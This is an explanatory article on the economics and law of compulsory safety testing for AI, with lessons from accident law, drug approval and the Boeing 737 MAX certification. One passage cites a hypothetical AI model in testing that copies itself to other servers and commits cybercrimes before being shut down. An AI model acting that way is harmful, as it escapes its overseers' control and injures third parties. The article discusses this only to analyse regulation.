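# Compulsory safety testing and safeguards for AI systems

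## Why too little safety is bought, and what law can do about it

Compulsory safety testing is a legal duty to examine a product for dangers, usually before anyone may sell or use it. A duty to install safeguards also requires the maker to adopt measures that make harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter, an isolated test environment, monitoring or a shutdown control. Governments have imposed both kinds of duty for decades on makers of medicines and aircraft and on operators of nuclear power stations. They have only recently extended them to artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union, California and Illinois are among the governments now imposing them on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

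The argument for compulsion begins with the people who build, buy and use an AI system. They benefit from it straight away and can easily ignore a low-probability hazard, meaning a harm that is unlikely in any one year but very large if it happens. Much of the damage would fall on people who had no part in the bargain. Economists who study accident law worked out most of this reasoning long before modern AI, when they were considering power stations, cars and factories. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School did much of that work.

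### A safeguard worth buying

An imaginary AI developer has a system with a 2-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident. A safeguard would cut the chance to 1 in 1,000 and cost $10 million a year. The expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its chance, is $40 million a year without the safeguard and $20 million with it. Spending $10 million therefore saves $20 million, but only as an average over a very long run, because in nearly every year there would be no accident with or without the safeguard.

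In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) described the general problem as minimizing x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm. For the imaginary developer, the total is 10 + 20 = 30 million with the safeguard and 0 + 40 = 40 million without it.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, can in principle lead the developer to the same answer. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was, so it bears the whole of x + p(x)h. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. American lawyers often express the negligence standard through a formula of the judge Learned Hand, which Weil sets out and criticises in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*. Under this formula, a defendant is at fault for leaving out a precaution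 if its burden is less than the expected harm it would prevent. The safeguard's burden of ten is less than the expected harm of twenty it would prevent, so a developer without it is negligent. If courts apply the formula correctly and the firm can pay, it buys the safeguard under either rule.

Strict liability and negligence lead to different amounts of risky activity. A developer that has installed the safeguard has met the Hand test, so under negligence it owes nothing for the remaining 1-in-1,000 chance of harm, which is an expected loss of $20 million a year to strangers. Suppose the system earns $15 million a year before the $10 million cost of the safeguard, and customers get no benefit beyond what they pay for. The firm keeps $5 million, but society as a whole is $15 million worse off. Negligence would let this business continue, whereas strict liability would end it. Economists call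 the strangers' loss an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it and receive no payment.

### Why it goes unbought

Most of that reasoning assumes that people judge the risk correctly and that the firm can pay. People can misjudge the risk. A buyer who treats a 2-in-1,000 chance as zero will pay nothing to halve it, and a founder who does the same sees a $10 million cost and no saving. The threat of damages does not solve this, because it affects the firm only through the firm's own estimate of the danger. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows formally that firms that underestimate a risk take systematically too little care even when they face liability, and that a regulator with better information can correct them.

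In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, thinks the AI industry is especially prone to such errors because it is young and full of venture-backed start-ups. He names overconfidence, availability bias (judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind) and the winner's curse, in which the most optimistic bidder tends to win. People can also overestimate a risk, for instance after a famous disaster, when examples come to mind very easily. In Shavell's model, people who overestimate a risk take more care, which partly makes up for other failings. The model doesn't show how large the misjudgement is for any given hazard, which has to be measured with surveys and experiments. Where people simply don't know the risks, publishing the facts may be enough.

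Even perfectly informed customers would not pay enough for the safeguard if most of the victims were third parties, people who neither built, bought nor used the system. If $2 billion of the $20 billion in harm would fall on the developer's own customers, they would pay up to $2 million a year to halve the risk. The other $18 million of annual benefit would go to third parties. Cars show the same split on a small scale, since a faulty brake endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who chose the car. The split can be extreme with AI. Trout's example of a catastrophic harm to third parties is a model still in testing that copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Such a model has no customers yet who could refuse to buy it.

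Liability ought to make the developer bear the $18 million, but a firm can't pay more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) observes that a person with $30,000 treats an accident costing $100,000 like one costing $30,000, because a court can take only $30,000. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. In another of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant capable of doing billions in damage, because it can lose no more than $100 million. It may also spend too little on running the plant safely.

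Suppose the imaginary developer is worth $5 billion. Under strict liability, the safeguard removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $5 billion, which is worth $5 million a year to the firm. The safeguard costs $10 million, so the firm doesn't buy it. A firm would have to be worth $10 billion to break even on the purchase.

Negligence does better because, as Shavell explains, care removes liability altogether, whereas under strict liability it only makes a payment less likely. A developer without the safeguard faces a 2-in-1,000 chance of losing everything, which is an expected loss of $10 million a year. A developer with it faces no liability, so the safeguard is worth exactly what it costs. But its value falls below its cost if victims might not sue or win. If there is only an even chance that they will, the safeguard is worth $5 million a year to the firm under negligence and $2.5 million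 under strict liability.

Safeguards are slightly cheaper for a firm that an accident could bankrupt, because if the accident happened, the firm would have lost that money anyway. But if the chance of an accident with the safeguard in place is 1 in 1,000, the discount on a $10 million safeguard is only about $10,000. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of judgment-proof behaviour, including one on drilling firms. Trout adds that for companies with considerable assets, the problem matters only for large catastrophes. The biggest AI developers are worth far more than $5 billion, so an accident would have to be correspondingly worse before the cap on their losses changed what they do.

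### Competition, and the claim that safety sells

Rivalry between developers makes all of this worse. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, argues that careful development takes time as well as money, and that delay hurts a developer if the first firm to market gets ahead in customers, data and research talent. Suppose the safeguard also delays the developer's yearly release by a few weeks, during which a rival takes $15 million of profit that the developer would have earned. The safeguard now costs the developer $25 million, but it still costs society only about $10 million, because the rival's gain cancels the developer's loss. Even a firm rich enough to pay for the whole accident, which values the safeguard at the full $20 million, would now rather do without it.

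Competition also makes the other causes worse. The founders who are most optimistic about a danger are likely to release first, and small firms have less to lose than one large firm. Safety research is mostly a fixed cost paid in advance, and Trout's review of the economic literature finds that firms get a smaller return on it when more competitors divide the market. Askell and colleagues call the result a collective action problem, because many developers would prefer that everyone were careful but each loses by being careful alone. They acknowledge that this assumes releasing first is valuable. Firms that arrive second can copy the leader's research and often do better, and if speed is worth little, the $15 million in the example shrinks towards zero.

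One objection is that customers and reputation already reward safety, and Askell and colleagues accept much of it. They note that customers who know which product is safer will buy it or pay more for it, that a bad accident damages a company's reputation and invites lawsuits and regulation, and that many people who work at AI companies care about what their products do. For accidents that hurt customers, Trout reports economic models in which market forces partly or fully replace liability. Where products are close substitutes, firms may even spend too much on safety to take customers from one another.

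The claim is weaker for the hazard in the example. Customers reward only the safety they can see, and few can assess a complex machine-learning model themselves. The studies in Trout also find that reputation works less well as competition increases. Developers also share a reputation as an industry. An AI equivalent of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would hurt careful and careless developers alike, so each has less reason to prevent it. A company's reputation is also part of its value. Once damages have wiped out a $5 billion firm, it has no reputation left to lose, so for an accident of that size, reputation adds nothing to the threat of damages, which was already too small.

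### Liability or rules in advance

Instead of waiting for harm, the law can impose duties in advance, such as testing, audits or approval (lawyers call this "ex ante regulation"). Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations for choosing between such regulation and liability after harm: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

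Liability usually makes better use of knowledge than regulation does, because each developer decides on safeguards using whatever it knows about its own system. A regulator who cannot tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them. In Shavell's 1983 model, the best such standard fits the firm of average risk, so low-risk firms do too much and high-risk firms too little. Suppose a second developer could cause at most a $5 billion accident, with the same odds and the same safeguard. The safeguard would save $5 million a year but cost $10 million, so a uniform rule requiring it would waste $5 million a year. The regulator may also have the odds wrong. For the first developer, the safeguard pays for itself only if the yearly chance of the accident is above 1 in 1,000, and with a new technology nobody can measure that chance with much confidence.

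Sometimes the state knows more about a danger than the people creating it. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives the example of an insecticide that the authorities know to be carcinogenic but its users do not. The threat of damages cannot deter people from a danger they are unaware of, so the state has to warn them or forbid the product. With AI, the knowledge is probably divided. A developer understands its model, but a security service may know more about who is trying to misuse it.

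The case for setting safety rules in advance is strong whenever an accident would cause more harm than the firm could pay for. It is also strong when a lawsuit is unlikely, which is common where a harm is hard to trace to its source or spread thinly over many people. Shavell illustrates the loss with a harm of 100 that is certain to happen unless the injurer spends 1 on care, which cuts its chance to 1 in 100. Suing would cost the victim 200, so nobody sues, the injurer takes no care, and society loses 100. If victims could be relied on to sue, the injurer would take care, and the expected cost to society, including the rare lawsuit, would be 4.

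It is harder to say whether courts or regulators cost less to run. Estimates that Shavell collected put legal and administrative costs at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. But courts cost nothing until someone is hurt, whereas inspectors and test reports cost money every year. For that reason *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a 1994 publication of the National Academy of Engineering, prefers lawsuits for very improbable events. This argument is reasonable when the harm would be modest, but much weaker when it would bankrupt the firm, and the same text counts inability to pay as a reason for regulation. In the example, the safeguard yields a net gain of $10 million a year, so the rule does more harm than good if the regulator's staff and the developer's paperwork together cost more than that for each developer.

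Shavell concluded in 1984 that actual law broadly follows these considerations, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to lawsuits and regulating large hazards to health or the environment directly. In the 1983 model, using both liability and regulation is generally best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because firms that pose more than the average danger will exceed the standard for fear of damages. But if firms have too little to lose or too little chance of being sued, liability won't move any of them past the minimum, and safety will depend entirely on the standard.

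Safety rules and lawsuits can also interfere with each other. A firm that has followed every rule may still face a ruinous lawsuit, and that prospect can discourage useful inventions as well as dangerous ones. Schwartzstein and Shleifer therefore argue that when an innovation is worth more to society than to the firm behind it, obeying safety standards should sometimes block lawsuits entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty.

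### How large a fine has to be

The most common sanction for breaking a rule is a civil penalty, which a public authority can recover whether or not anyone was harmed. Shavell points out that a fine for a dangerous act can be far smaller than damages for a rare accident and still deter, because the authority can impose it without waiting for an accident. Under strict liability, only a firm worth $10 billion or more would buy the safeguard, but if the authority caught every breach, a fine of just over $10 million would persuade even a firm worth a few tens of millions to buy it.

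Authorities do not catch every breach, so fines have to be larger than the gain from breaking the rules. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, starts from the rule that a party which cares only about average gains and losses will commit an act if the gain exceeds the expected sanction. To deter such a party, the fine must exceed the gain divided by the chance of being caught. Skipping the safeguard saves the firm $10 million a year, so if the authority catches one breach in ten, the fine must exceed $100 million. At the same odds, a legal maximum of $1 million would cost the firm $100,000 on average, or 1 per cent of what it saves. Under competition, skipping the safeguard also avoids $15 million of lost sales, which raises the gain to $25 million and the fine needed to more than $250 million.

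Setting the fine at exactly the $100 million threshold would be unwise, because the authority may misestimate the firm's saving. If it thinks the safeguard costs $9 million and fines the firm $90 million, breaking the rule is profitable again. Shavell prefers to base penalties on the harm. The safeguard prevents $20 million of expected harm a year, and dividing by the same one-in-ten chance gives a fine of $200 million, which leaves plenty of room for error. But the authority must then estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened.

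The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the fine. If the authority catches half of all breaches, a fine just above $20 million is enough. If it catches fewer than 1 in 500, the fine would have to exceed the firm's entire $5 billion, and the judgment-proof problem returns. How many breaches it catches depends partly on what the rule requires. Shavell noted that insurers can cheaply verify whether a safety device is in place but may struggle to tell how well a utility trains its operators, and a government inspector has the same difficulty. Frequent inspection also helps because people who would dismiss a 2-in-1,000 chance of disaster are less likely to dismiss a 1-in-10 chance of a fine.

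### The tools

Fines are only one of the tools lawmakers have. If a firm has too little money for a fine to deter it, the state can forbid the act until someone has checked it, as it does with running a power plant without a licence. The regimes for medicines, aircraft, road vehicles, nuclear power and AI use different combinations of seven tools.

| Tool | What it involves | What it depends on |
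|---|---|---|
| Approval | A public body must agree before a product goes on sale | A public body that knows enough to judge |
| Self-certification | The maker declares that its own product meets the standard | A real chance of exposing false declarations |
| Audit | An outside body checks the developer's conduct or its models | Independence from the firm under review |
| Reporting | The developer publishes its safety plans or tells an authority about accidents | Someone who reads the reports and can act on them |
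| Liability | The firm pays for harm after it has happened | Victims who sue and a firm that can pay |
| Compulsory insurance | The firm must hold cover, and pays for the risk through yearly premiums | Insurers able to tell careful firms from careless ones |
| Penalties | The firm pays for breaking a rule, harm or no harm | Fines larger than the saving divided by the chance of being caught |

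## Medicines: compulsory testing in stages, and an economic model of it for AI

Medicines have needed approval before sale for most of a century. Until 1938 an American company could sell a new drug without finding out whether it was poisonous. In 1937 a Tennessee firm called Massengill dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a chemical relative of antifreeze to make a liquid that would appeal to children. The mixture killed 107 people, according to *Milestones US Food and Drug Law History*, a chronology from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines. Massengill had told the truth about the ingredients. Its only offence, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, was to call the product an elixir, a name the rules reserved for medicines containing ethanol.

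The FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act* credits the public outcry with getting a stronger drug bill passed after five years stuck in Congress. From 1938, companies had to supply scientific proof that a new drug was safe before they sold it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs*. But a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object within a set time.

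That default nearly let thalidomide through. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, held the sedative back by repeatedly asking for more evidence. Meanwhile, the American company that wanted to sell it gave tablets to some 20,000 people through their doctors in the name of research. Abroad, the drug caused thousands of severe birth defects. The FDA's *Part III* traces the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 to this narrow escape. The amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, ended automatic approval and put human trials under FDA supervision.

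A safety law should require proof that a drug works, because nobody can judge whether its risks are acceptable without knowing its benefits. A 1-in-1,000 chance of liver failure may be worth taking for a drug that cures cancer, but not for one that does nothing.

### Widening exposure step by step

After a company tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, the FDA has 30 days to stop it from starting trials on people. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 volunteers and looks for the safe dose. Phase 2 gives the drug to up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 to between 300 and 3,000, often over several years. By the FDA's rough figures, about 70 per cent of drugs pass phase 1, a third pass phase 2 and 25 to 30 per cent pass phase 3.

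Each phase exposes only as many people as the evidence so far can justify. Suppose a drug poisons one person in five. A phase 1 trial with 30 volunteers would almost certainly reveal this after poisoning about six of them, whereas selling the drug to 100,000 people without a trial would poison 20,000. A harm that affects one person in 100 has a 74 per cent chance of not appearing among 30 volunteers, but only a 5 per cent chance of not appearing among 300 patients.

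### What a clean trial proves

Even a large trial with no bad outcomes leaves room for a rare harm. If the harm strikes each patient independently with probability p, the chance that none of n patients suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually accept a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so they look for the rate at which a clean trial would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

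If no cases of a harm appear in a trial of 3,000 patients, 3/n is one in 1,000, so the company can say with the usual 95 per cent confidence only that the harm affects no more than about one patient in 1,000. If two million people then took the drug, up to 2,000 of them could suffer it. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients, and ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million. The same arithmetic applies to the number of miles a driverless car must cover before anyone can call it safe.

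The rule also overstates what a trial can detect, because it assumes that doctors would recognise a single case as caused by the drug. Heart attacks, for example, also happen to people who take no drug, so researchers have to compare two groups and look for a difference, which takes far more patients.

### A drug that passed, and what followed

The FDA approved troglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Rezulin, in January 1997. About 2,500 patients had taken it in trials. None had suffered liver failure, but 1.9 per cent had raised liver enzymes, a sign of liver damage, compared with 0.6 per cent of those on a placebo. By the time the drug left the American market in March 2000, about 1.9 million people had used it. David Graham and colleagues (2003), in *Troglitazone-Induced Liver Failure*, counted 94 cases of liver failure reported to the FDA.

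That is about one case for every 20,000 users. At that rate, 88 out of 100 trials of this size (2,500 patients) would have found no liver failure. The true rate was probably higher, because doctors don't report every case. If they reported only a tenth of them, the rate was one in 2,000, and 29 out of 100 such trials would still have found none. The enzyme results were a warning, but the trials couldn't show how often liver failure would follow.

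Monitoring after sale is meant to fill this gap by treating the public as a further, much larger trial. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the FDA, and companies must pass on serious and unexpected ones within 15 days. Such reports are cheap to collect and can reveal very rare harms. But *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), a review of 37 studies, found that the typical system missed 94 per cent of reactions. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug without trouble. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order further studies after approval, and the agency now also searches the insurance and medical records of millions of patients.

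A drug can go on causing harm after the danger is discovered. Before troglitazone's withdrawal, the FDA had strengthened the drug's warnings and recommended regular blood tests, but Graham and colleagues (2001) found that fewer than 5 per cent of patients had received all the recommended tests by their third month on it. A safeguard that relies on millions of separate decisions by doctors and patients is much weaker than one built into the product.

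### The cost of waiting

Delaying a useful drug also harms people, but nobody reports that harm to the FDA. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to measure the loss in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. American companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman blamed the 1962 amendments for the fall and found little sign that they had reduced the share of ineffective drugs. He estimated that the net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their prescriptions.

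Critics answered that the count treats a trivial drug and a lifesaving one alike, and that companies everywhere may have been running out of easy discoveries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) tested the second explanation in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* by comparing the United States with Britain, whose controls were looser. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened in the United States without the stricter rules, those rules roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, and other causes tripled it. A doubling is still a large effect, but much smaller than Peltzman's raw numbers suggest.

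A later change in the law provides cleaner evidence. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that allowed the FDA to hire more reviewers and decide faster. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe cost no more than 56,000. The longer wait for officials to read the evidence had apparently done more harm than good. We can infer little about shorter trials from this estimate, because the companies still had to produce the same proof.

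### A model of testing for AI

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) used an economic model to examine how well compulsory testing would work for AI. The model has one developer, a population of households, and two periods, a short trial followed by long use. The developer first decides how novel to make its algorithm. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but the harm its use does to everybody is more uncertain. Neither the developer nor the regulator knows the size of that harm in advance, though they agree on the probabilities. In the first period, the developer can sell to everyone or run a beta test by releasing the product to a small group. A test of any size reveals the harm exactly.

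The developer charges users the most they would pay, so its revenue equals their whole benefit. It suffers the same harm as any one household and ignores the harm to everyone else. If there are 99 households and the developer's algorithm would earn $1 million, the developer withdraws it only if its own share of the harm exceeds $1 million. The 100 of them together would be better off withdrawing it once the harm exceeds $10,000 each. When the harm to each is between those figures, the developer keeps selling a product that does more harm than good. For the same reason, it also skips tests that would be worth running.

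Suppose a regulator takes over the decisions about testing and release, as the FDA does, and blocks any algorithm that would do more than $10,000 of harm to each person. One that does $9,000 of harm to each still passes, and the developer counts only $9,000 of the community's $900,000 loss. The developer therefore still designs products that are too novel and too risky, because the regulator can reject finished products but doesn't decide what gets built. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* (2024), which presented the model to general readers, reported that safety tests akin to clinical trials were unlikely to be an effective check on their own.

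Under full liability, a developer in this model would have to compensate the other 99 households for any harm, so it would gain exactly what the community gains. It would then test, release and design as the community would wish, without any order to test. But a developer may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes. This is the judgment-proof problem, which the model represents by capping damages at the developer's revenue. Suppose the algorithm is equally likely to be harmless or to do $4 million of harm in total. Releasing it untested costs the community $1 million on average, since the benefit is $1 million and the expected harm is $2 million. The developer keeps $1 million in revenue if the algorithm is harmless and pays it all out in damages if not. After its own small share of the harm, it expects to gain about $480,000, so it releases the algorithm untested.

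Requiring the developer to test first removes the gamble. If the test reveals the $4 million harm, the developer withdraws the product, because damages would take all the revenue and it would still suffer its own share of the harm. If the algorithm is harmless, the developer sells it. The developer and the community each expect to gain $500,000. Because their interests match at every level of novelty, the developer chooses the level that is best for both. It doesn't need anyone's approval to sell, because the threat of damages is enough to make it withdraw a harmful product.

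The community forgoes some use of the product during the trial. This loss is unnecessary if the product was safe enough to release at once, but it is small if the trial takes up little of the product's life. This is why Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome when testing causes little loss.

This conclusion depends heavily on the test revealing whether an accident will happen. The imaginary developer from earlier is worth $5 billion and runs a 2-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $20 billion accident. A perfect test might show everyone that the chance was exactly 2 in 1,000, but not whether the accident would happen, and the developer would still be judgment-proof.

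### When developers and regulators disagree

In later versions of the model, some uncertainty remains after testing. In the September 2024 revision, Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that combining testing with approval did not guarantee an efficient result, because developers might still choose the wrong level of innovation. In the March 2025 version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) found that the same combination reaches the best outcome. The conclusion changed partly because the newer model starts with an existing algorithm, so the developer no longer chooses how risky a product to design. The newer result therefore applies to decisions about a finished product, and the earlier objection to relying on approval still applies to decisions about what to build.

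The newer versions also assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and that regulators cannot see how optimistic each one is. AI researchers disagree widely about the dangers. The latest version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), contrasts Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about them, with Yann LeCun, who has dismissed such fears as overblown. As in Shavell's model, the prospect of paying damages does not restrain optimistic developers enough. A tax on release, set in advance from the regulator's own estimate of the harm, could correct this if it were higher for more optimistic developers. But the regulator would have to ask developers what they believe, and each would pretend to be worried in order to pay less.

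A limit on the number of users avoids the problem. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society, so each wants to run a larger trial than is best for society and to release too readily afterwards. The same limit therefore restrains them all, and the regulator doesn't need to know their beliefs.

The resulting rule has two stages. If the expected harm to everyone is smaller than the benefit, the regulator allows immediate release. Otherwise it permits a trial with a capped number of users. After the trial, it compares harm and benefit again and either allows release to everyone or orders the developer to withdraw the product. Britain's financial regulator has run a similar system of supervised trials since 2015, and more than 50 others have copied it. Proposals in Washington for government review of AI models before release resemble the first stage.

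The best size for a trial balances the value of the knowledge it produces against the harm it does. In the newer model, a trial may reveal nothing, but larger trials are less likely to fail in this way. Suppose a trial with 10,000 users is certain to be informative and one with 2,500 has an even chance. Each user adds an expected $100 of net harm, and the knowledge would be worth $1 million. Under the paper's formula, the best trial has 2,500 users. It does an expected $250,000 of net harm and produces, on average, $500,000 worth of knowledge. An optimistic developer that put the net harm at $50 per user would choose a trial with 10,000 users.

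### Does a small trial reveal the harm?

The main weakness of this argument, as the rule of three shows, is that the model assumes everyone can tell whether a trial has been informative. If it hasn't, beliefs stay as they were and a risky algorithm has to be withdrawn. In practice, a trial in which nothing goes wrong looks the same whether the product is harmless or the harm is rare. If a harm affects one user in 100,000, a trial with 2,500 users has a 97.5 per cent chance of missing it, and release to a million households would then lead to about ten cases. A regulator that took the clean trial as proof of safety would be making a mistake that was easy to make with the troglitazone trials.

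AI makes the problem worse in some ways. The likely victims in a drug trial are the patients themselves, so doctors know whom to examine, whereas an AI system used for fraud harms strangers who do not know that a trial is under way. The economic model also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, as it does with a medicine. That suits AI systems that spread false information, but a single criminal using a capable system may do more damage than a million ordinary customers, and is unlikely to be among 2,500 volunteers. Developers also alter their systems after release, whereas a tablet stays as it was in the trial. Red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, can reveal some dangers that no sample of ordinary users would. Guerreiro and colleagues mention it but, for simplicity, leave it out of their latest model.

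The second stage also requires the developer to be able to withdraw the product. If release is irreversible, a trial has no value in the economic model, and the regulator should permit algorithms whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. This would apply to a developer that publishes its AI model for anyone to download.

Tests can also be expensive. The 2023 conclusion assumed that a trial takes up a small fraction of a product's useful life, but if a leading AI model earns money for only a year before a successor replaces it, a three-month trial uses up a quarter of that time. Developers can shorten the delay by testing during development, and some voluntarily restrict early access. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic, which first released its Claude Mythos model to a limited group in April 2026 to learn about the risks.

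Finally, the model measures success by the regulator's beliefs. If the optimistic developer is right about the danger, the two-stage rule delays or blocks a good product. The model also leaves out the pressures on officials. The public can see the victims of a drug that the FDA approved too soon, but not the victims of one it approved too late. This tempts officials to refuse approval, and an AI regulator would face the same temptation.

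### When buyers' losses pay for safety

Compulsory testing adds least where a product's failures already cost its buyers money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. The agencies lose reputation or face penalties for such mistakes, while the provider bears no direct loss. The provider still has a reason to make the model safer, because an agency that expects fewer losses will agree to a higher fee.

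The provider invests in safety training, each agency bargains over its fee, and the agencies can then add their own training. Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because an agency that reduces its losses takes business from the others. The provider may spend too little, because its training helps every customer but it collects only part of the gain. Its share depends on its bargaining power. The agencies would together be willing to pay more, but each negotiates alone.

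All of these results depend on buyers bearing losses. In Tsoy's formulas, if buyers face no avoidable loss, neither the provider nor the agencies pay for any extra safety training. A chatbot that helps a stranger commit fraud costs the travel agency nothing unless it leads to a court award, a fine or bad publicity.

Making the provider liable as well can raise or lower investment, depending on how much of the new liability the provider can avoid by being careful. In Tsoy's result, investment rises and falls with the product of two amounts, the margin the business would earn with a perfectly safe model and the avoidable loss from accidents. Suppose the margin is 50 cents and the avoidable loss is 2 cents, so the product is 100. If a new liability adds 1 cent of avoidable loss and 5 cents of unavoidable cost, the product becomes 45 × 3 = 135, and investment rises. If it adds only 0.2 cents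 of avoidable loss and 10 cents of unavoidable cost, the product becomes 40 × 2.2 = 88, and investment falls. In the second case the liability works mostly as a tax, which shrinks the business and with it the return on making the model safer.

In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes nothing except the fee, because the provider passes the cost on. This holds only if the agencies could have paid the damages. If they are small firms that a large claim would bankrupt, moving the liability to a richer provider adds to the incentive for safety.

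Auditing the provider can also raise the provider's spending without making the final product safer. Suppose the agencies want 100 units of safety in total, and the provider supplies 40 while each agency adds 60. If auditors require 70 from the provider, each agency cuts its contribution to 30 and the total stays at 100. Only a requirement above 100 makes the product safer. A minimum standard for the final product must also exceed 100 to make it safer, but a standard that is too strict may lead firms to stop using the model or the provider to leave the market. Tsoy finds no case in which a weak standard reduces safety, although it could in an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari.

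Higher fines for accidents increase the avoidable loss, which raises investment but lowers profits. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, but the public has to pay for them. A tax on the firms that benefit could partly finance a subsidy to the provider, so that the firms would collectively fund what they fail to fund when each bargains alone.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that work and fines large enough to make everyone comply. A medicines regulator can get close to full compliance fairly cheaply, because a company that skips the trials cannot get approval, and pharmacies cannot lawfully sell a new drug without it. An authority that relies on audits and fines has to discover each breach before it can impose a fine.

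## Aircraft: the Boeing 737 MAX and testing delegated to the maker

Airliners, like medicines, need official approval before the public can use them, but no trial could be long enough to show that an airliner is safe. American and European rules require any failure that would destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through test flights would take three billion hours without such a failure. Manufacturers calculate the rate instead, and their own employees do much of the checking on the government's behalf.

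The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, approved the Boeing 737 MAX under this system in March 2017. By March 2019 two of the new aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people.

### One in a billion

The target comes from accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of those accidents, or about one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had roughly 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this risk equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

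To show that a design meets the target, the manufacturer writes a safety assessment. Engineers list the ways each system could fail and rate the effects as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A hazardous failure may happen no more than once in ten million hours, and a major one no more than once in 100,000. The engineers then combine the failure rates of the parts. A sensor that gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours falls far short of the catastrophic standard on its own. But if a disaster requires two such sensors, independent of each other, to fail in the same hour, the expected rate is once in ten billion hours. The guidance also rules out any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however rare that failure is.

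The rating therefore determines how much redundancy a system needs, and it often depends on a forecast of what the pilots will do. A fault may be rated as major if the pilots are expected to correct it in time, even though it would destroy the aircraft if they did not.

### Boeing staff acting for the FAA

American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to judge, on its behalf, whether a design complies with the rules. Regulators in most countries delegate in some form, because manufacturers employ most of the people who understand the aircraft. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported that Boeing's delegated unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers, to cover all of Boeing's airliners.

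The Department of Transportation's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) records that the FAA and Boeing divided the MAX's certification into 93 plans. The FAA delegated 35 of them to Boeing at the start and more as its confidence in the design grew. It at first kept responsibility for the safety documents for the flight-control software involved in both crashes, but later delegated that to Boeing too.

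The FAA also examined only part of the aircraft, because it treated the MAX as an amendment to its 1967 approval of the original 737. Boeing had to justify only the changes and whatever they affected. It obtained an exception from a modern rule on cockpit alerts after arguing that a system to help pilots rank simultaneous warnings would be impractical and expensive to install.

### A rating that depended on four seconds

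The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. It acted when a sensor on the fuselage showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

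Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed. In March 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and, according to a government timeline reported by Insurance Journal (2020), let it move the stabiliser more than four times as far. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing did not then redo its analysis of what would happen if parts failed.

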